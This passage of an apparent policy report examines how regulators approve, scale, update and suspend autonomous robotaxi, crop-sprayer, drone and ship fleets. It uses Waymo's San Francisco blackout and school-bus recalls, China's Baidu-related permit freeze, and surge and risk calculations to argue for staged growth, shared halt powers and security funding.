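| UN No. 26 | Depends on national law | Much the same as No. 185 | Left to national law | As for No. 185 |
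| EU, robotaxis | Approval authority; member state for the service | Safety case and tests | No. 155 and No. 156 | Not in the approval; perhaps under NIS2 |
| EU, sprayers | Usually the manufacturer | Risk assessment and technical file | Machinery Regulation; Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 | Pesticide exposure counts |
| UK | National authority, with local consent for taxi-like services | Set in secondary rules | Set in secondary rules | Through permits and consultation |
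| US federal | The manufacturer | Its own certificate | None that binds | No |
| California | Two state agencies | Certificates, test records, passenger safety plan | Industry practice, on the manufacturer's word | Emergency duties once in service |
| China | Industry ministry; city for the service | Tests against national standards; pilot results | GB 44495 and GB 44496 | Through city permits and staffing ratios |
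| EU drones, riskier flights | Aviation authority | Assessment of the operation | Added separately | People below count; nature through flight zones |
| Ships | Flag state, often with a classification society | Assessment of ship, route and shore crew | Class rules; safety management code | Marine environment counts |

### The 5% claim before the authorities

An operator of 1,000 robotaxis might tell these authorities that no single fault or intrusion stops more than 5% of its fleet. No regime in the table requires that claim, and the regimes cover some of the four protections behind it better than others.

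| Protection | Nearest legal requirement | What the operator can leave unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Separate servers | No. 155: consider server outages and plan recovery | How many cars depend on one server |
| Staggered updates | No. 156: protect updates and recover from failed ones | How many cars get a faulty version before anyone notices |
| Local fallback | No. 185: fall back to a mitigated risk condition | Whether 50 cars can park in the same streets |
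| Remote staff for a surge | China's ratio; Britain's operator licence | Elsewhere, almost everything |

The local fallback has the best legal support and helps against the widest range of causes. An approval authority can test it thoroughly with one car, but that test can't show whether parking spaces would run out if many cars needed them at once.

Another weakness is that No. 185 places its duties on the manufacturer, although the operator decides how many cars run in a district, how the hotline is staffed and when to suspend service. When one company both makes and operates the cars, an official can at least ask it about both roles. If the operator buys cars from one company and driving software from another, each supplier can submit a sound safety case for its own part, but nobody has to produce one for the fleet. Britain and its vehicle approval agency have suggested approving driving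 systems separately from the cars that carry them, so that each carmaker would not have to repeat the same audit. They acknowledge that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

Under mutual recognition, a car that one country approves can go on sale in another whose authority never saw the full safety case. The assessor may know little about the narrow streets, tram lines or earthquake risk of the city where the car is used. Manufacturers are supposed to account for national differences, but safety also depends on the layout of individual junctions, which varies within a country.

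For the 50 sprayers, European law requires the manufacturer to consider both pesticide reaching the environment and malicious interference, though the manufacturer usually assesses its own compliance. In the United States, no federal authority approves the sprayer as a machine. The Environmental Protection Agency approves the pesticide and its label, and using the product against the label is illegal. If a corrupted map caused a fivefold overdose in 50 valleys at once, it would break that rule, but only once the pesticide had been sprayed.

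Officials can fill some of these gaps by attaching conditions to permits. For the robotaxis, conditions could limit how many cars one command may stop in a district, require a drill with traffic signals out and no remote agents, and make the operator release updates in stages. For the sprayers, a condition could require a physical limit on the flow. Such conditions are possible where an authority licenses the operation, as with British taxi services, Chinese pilot programs, European drone flights and California's passenger services. San Francisco can't impose them because the state issues the permits, but it can file comments with the commission, as it did after the blackout.

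## Enlarging, updating and suspending a deployed system

Officials write permit conditions with a particular fleet in mind, and those conditions may no longer suit the fleet after it changes. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo explained that its cars' confirmation requests dated from its "early deployment" and that it was now "refining them to match our current scale". The company had enlarged its fleet for years without adjusting this procedure, and discovered the mismatch during the blackout.

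Recall filings give a rough picture of the growth of Waymo's fleet. Waymo counted 1,212 affected vehicles in May 2025 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*), 3,067 that December and 3,871 in July 2026. These aren't exact fleet sizes, because each recall covers particular software. Weekly mileage also grew, from about two million miles in October 2025, according to NHTSA, to about four million in February 2026, according to Waymo.

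Growth is only one reason an approval becomes outdated. New software can change behaviour that an assessor has already checked. Attackers improve, as AISI's tests show. A car's surroundings also change, even if the car stays the same. By August 2026, Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities, where they kept meeting situations they had "no script to handle", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

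### How many requests the staff can answer

A surge calculation shows what growth does to a procedure that once worked. Suppose the imaginary operator runs all 1,000 of its robotaxis in one city. Hoodline (2025) gives a similar number for Waymo in San Francisco, between 800 and 1,000. The other assumptions are:

- The operator has 23 remote agents, who each need 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer 46 requests a minute.
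- On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every 40 minutes, which makes 25 requests a minute.
- A blackout covers a third of the city, with 333 cars in it. Each car there reaches a dark signal every three minutes and asks for confirmation at one in four, so it drives for 12 minutes between requests.

The dark district adds 333 ÷ 12, or about 28 requests a minute. The total is 53, and the staff can answer 46.

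The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car reaches no new signals. After the ordinary requests, the agents have time for 21 answers a minute in the dark district. Each car there therefore gets an answer every 333 ÷ 21 = 15.9 minutes on average. It drives for 12 of those minutes and waits for the rest:

wait = N/c − t

N is the number of cars in the blackout, c is the number of answers per minute still available to them, and t is the driving time between requests. The wait is 3.9 minutes, and about 81 cars are stopped at dark signals at any moment.

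The operator would need at least 27 agents to avoid this queue, plus a few more because requests don't arrive evenly. If the cars sent a request at every second signal, the operator would need 41. A permit could base the required number of agents on a blackout scenario instead of an ordinary day.

Keeping a fixed ratio of agents to cars isn't enough to prevent blocked streets. If the operator doubles both its fleet and its staff, the average wait stays at 3.9 minutes, but 163 cars are now stopped in the same streets, compared with eight for a fleet of 100 at the same ratio. An operator that tracked only the average wait would not notice that the stopped cars had gone from being a nuisance to blocking a district.

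### What Waymo changed after the blackout

Waymo's main change was to give its cars information about regional outages, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example above, this would be more effective than hiring more agents. If the cars requested help at one dark signal in 20 instead of one in four, those in the district would add fewer than six requests a minute, and 23 agents could answer every request.

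Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and more work with first responders, over 25,000 of whom it had already trained. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Sam Cooper conceded that "we did not perform well in that regard" (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). According to SFCTA, city officials and the company agreed at the hearing that first responders have to move too many disabled cars.

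These changes address the right problem, but Waymo has published no drill or measurement that shows how well they work. An official would need to know how often the cars now send requests to the agents at dark signals. To judge any added risk of a collision, the official would also need to know how often the agents corrected the software at those signals before the changes.

### Growing in stages

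An official can tie each increase in the fleet to evidence from the one before. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Cars in the city | What the operator shows before it may reach this number |
|---|---|
| 50 | In 30 varied drills without server, phone network or agents, every car leaves the traffic lane and parks |
| 300 | Fifty cars park in one district at the same time with the signals off; agents answer a simulated blackout load within two minutes |
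| 1,000 | The same tests with 150 cars; crews collect every car that can't move itself within two hours |
| Each further doubling | The same tests at the new scale, and an independent review of whatever has changed |

The steps can't be too large, because a drill with 50 cars shows little about how 1,000 would compete for parking spaces. The cap should also limit how many cars may gather in one district. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, suggested capping self-driving cars at 5% of California's rideshare vehicles. That cap would protect drivers' jobs, but it wouldn't keep the cars from gathering in one place.

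California already has a checkpoint of this kind, because Waymo has to ask the Public Utilities Commission before it expands. In a letter about one such request, Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the commission, says staff asked Waymo for more information. Waymo's reply covered unaccompanied minors and the safety of riders during operational disruptions, which both concern people inside the cars. The commission could also ask for a blackout drill at this step.

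Events that should reopen the decision between stages include a mass stoppage, a failed drill, a published attack on a part the cars share, and a repeat of an incident that a repair was supposed to prevent. The official need not start again each time if the assurance case records which assumptions each claim depends on, because the operator can then redo only the claims the event affects.

### When an update passes its trial

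Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a fault can get past the first batch of a staged release. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software update changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this problem before, and the update had a different purpose. Cities want robotaxis to clear the way for fire engines, but a rule that makes cars move more readily could cause the same mistake.

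The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known incident to 22 September. It links 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from the 51 days between 25 September and 14 November. If all 3,067 affected cars drove every day, that is about one citation for every 13,000 days a car drove. At that rate, a trial batch of 50 cars would have had a 0.4% chance of getting a citation in a day, and 500 cars would have had a 42% chance over two weeks. Citations miss some incidents, including the first, so careful monitoring could catch the fault sooner. But a small batch mainly catches faults that show up at once, such as cars that fail to start. For rarer faults, an operator has to test the new version in the situations where a fault would matter, for example with a real bus on a closed road.

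An operator should also be able to roll the cars back to the previous version. Waymo chose to write a correction, which reached the last car eight weeks after the first known incident. A rollback might have been faster, though it would have removed any improvements in the new version. Rollback also creates a security problem, because an intruder who can trigger it can reinstall a version with a known flaw. Cars should therefore accept an old version only if the operator has approved it again, and the operator should withdraw that approval as soon as someone finds a serious flaw in it.

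### A patch and a hazard

Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, claimed the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. The Austin school district had counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year, one of them moments after a student had crossed in front of the car. According to Government Technology, the district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

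On the morning of 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first to stop. It asked a remote agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

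The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. If its account is right, the November correction couldn't have prevented this incident, because the misjudgment about obstructing the bus played no part in it. The correction addressed one cause of cars passing buses while children board, and the wrong answer from Michigan was another. The incident also weakens the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car requests advice when its confidence is low, so it may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

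On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy for school bus safety violations was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A query is not a finding that the remedy failed, and NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

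The incident rate may have fallen even though most of the incidents came after the remedy was complete. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 in the eight weeks before completion and 60 in the 50 weeks after. The cars would have driven 16 million miles in the first period, at two million a week, and 200 million in the second, at four million a week. The rate would have fallen from 2.5 incidents per million miles to 0.3, a drop of 88%. The remedy could have worked fairly well and still left a hazard that an official shouldn't ignore.

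Waymo says it has received no citations since March, a period of roughly 24 school weeks. By the rule of three, this suggests a current rate below about one citation in eight weeks, compared with 12 in the seven weeks before the correction. That is encouraging if the record is complete, but Waymo chose when to start counting, and a violation is cited only if there is a camera or police officer to record it. A better measure would be violations per stopped bus encountered. If the cars encountered 15,000 stopped buses without passing any, the rate would probably be below one in 5,000.

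### Suspending part of a service

An operator can restrict its cars while it looks for a cause. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove at reduced speed into floodwater on a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

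Restrictions can end too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into motorway roadworks. After six such events in Phoenix in April, Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted motorway driving again until it had found and addressed the root causes, and resumed on 25 June with new software. The April measures targeted closures planned in advance, but the May events happened differently, much as with the school buses.

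In both cases Waymo chose the restriction itself. The Austin school district asked it to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children travel. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The request would have stopped its business for eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and the company believed its software was already fixed. The district's caution looks justified given what happened in January. A narrower measure, such as routing cars away from bus stops during those hours, might have protected the children with less lost business.

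### China's freeze

After at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan, Chinese authorities held back the whole industry's growth. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes an April 2026 meeting between three national agencies and officials from cities with robotaxis. The agencies asked local governments to carry out a full self-review and improve safety monitoring. Meanwhile, companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped during the investigation, while competitors such as Pony AI and WeRide continued their existing services.

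The freeze was a sensible first response while the cause was unknown. It kept the problem from growing and took nothing away from passengers elsewhere. But it also held back companies whose systems may have had nothing in common with Baidu's, and narrowing the freeze once the cause was known would have been fairer.

The authorities resumed issuing permits in July, but only for testing. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that each city must first make its own safety assessment, and that the software company Momenta was among the first to get a permit, for road tests in Shenzhen. The authorities were not yet allowing commercial service without human supervision.

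Very little of this process was public. When Bloomberg reported the freeze, the ministries hadn't answered its questions and Baidu hadn't commented on the cause. The police had said only that a system fault was likely. Public reports of the resumption don't describe a fault, a repair or any test that a company had to pass. The reviews may have been thorough, but a foreign official can't use the new permits as evidence that the weakness is gone.

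### Who may halt a fleet

During the blackout, San Francisco's mayor sent Waymo's chief executive five texts in three hours about cars blocking traffic from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. He had to ask rather than give orders because the state, not the city, regulates robotaxis. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law school centre, describes local officials as often among the "best informed and yet least empowered" people in this field.

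No single party should hold every power to halt the fleet. The operator knows where its cars are, the city knows where its ambulances need to go, and the state can withdraw a permit. A permit can assign each type of order to whoever has the relevant knowledge, taking into account the harm a forged order would do.

| Order | Who may give it | What a forged order would do |
|---|---|---|
| Send no new trips into a district | A city dispatcher or the operator, alone | Passengers wait or take a bus |
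| Leave a district | A city dispatcher or the operator, alone | Cars crowd the neighbouring streets |
| Finish all trips and return to the depot | Two people, one from the operator and one from the regulator | The city loses the service for a day |
| Stop immediately | One person at the operator, for one car at a time | One car blocks a lane |

No one can order the whole fleet to stop immediately. Such an order might help if an intruder had taken control of the cars, but it would also give an intruder the easiest way to block the city. A safe stop order for a drone or a ship has to end in a landing or at an anchorage, because a drone can't halt in the air and a ship that stops its engine in a narrow channel may drift onto the rocks.

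Each additional organisation that can halt the fleet gives attackers another account to steal. Suppose ten agencies each have an account, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing control of it in a year. The chance that at least one does is almost 10%. If a large halt needs accounts from two agencies that don't share a log-in service, the chance that attackers get enough accounts in a year falls to about 0.4%.

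Britain raised a related problem with the UN's cybersecurity group in April 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs records. The new UN rules on automated driving allow an operator to switch off the driving system remotely. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but doesn't define how to manage risks from customers, such as operators. If hackers broke into an operator's systems, a car could therefore carry out an unauthorised request. Britain proposed that manufacturers identify these risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need. That would help, but the car should also limit which commands it accepts from any operator.

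### Vehicles whose maker has closed

Once a manufacturer closes, nobody is left to carry out its continuing duties under Regulation No. 155. Germany raised this problem at the UN in May 2026, and no halt order solves it.

One answer is to let another company take over. The manufacturer would deposit its source code, test results and signing keys with an independent body. The successor would still need engineers who understand the software, and the keys would attract attackers, because anyone who stole them could send an update to every car.

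Security support also needs funding. A team of 20 engineers at $200,000 each costs $4 million a year, or $4,000 per car for a fleet of 1,000. The official could require the manufacturer to set aside three years of this money before deployment. For a fleet of 50, the cost would be $80,000 per car per year, so retiring the cars is more realistic. The permit should then require the operator to withdraw them within a fixed time after security support ends. A built-in expiry date could enforce this, but the cars would have to check it at the depot before setting out, or they might all stop in traffic on the same day.

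A robotaxi will soon go out of service without its company's servers and staff, but a crop sprayer may outlast its manufacturer by decades. Before a sprayer is sold, officials therefore have to require protections that need no maintenance, such as a narrow fitting in the supply line that limits the flow.
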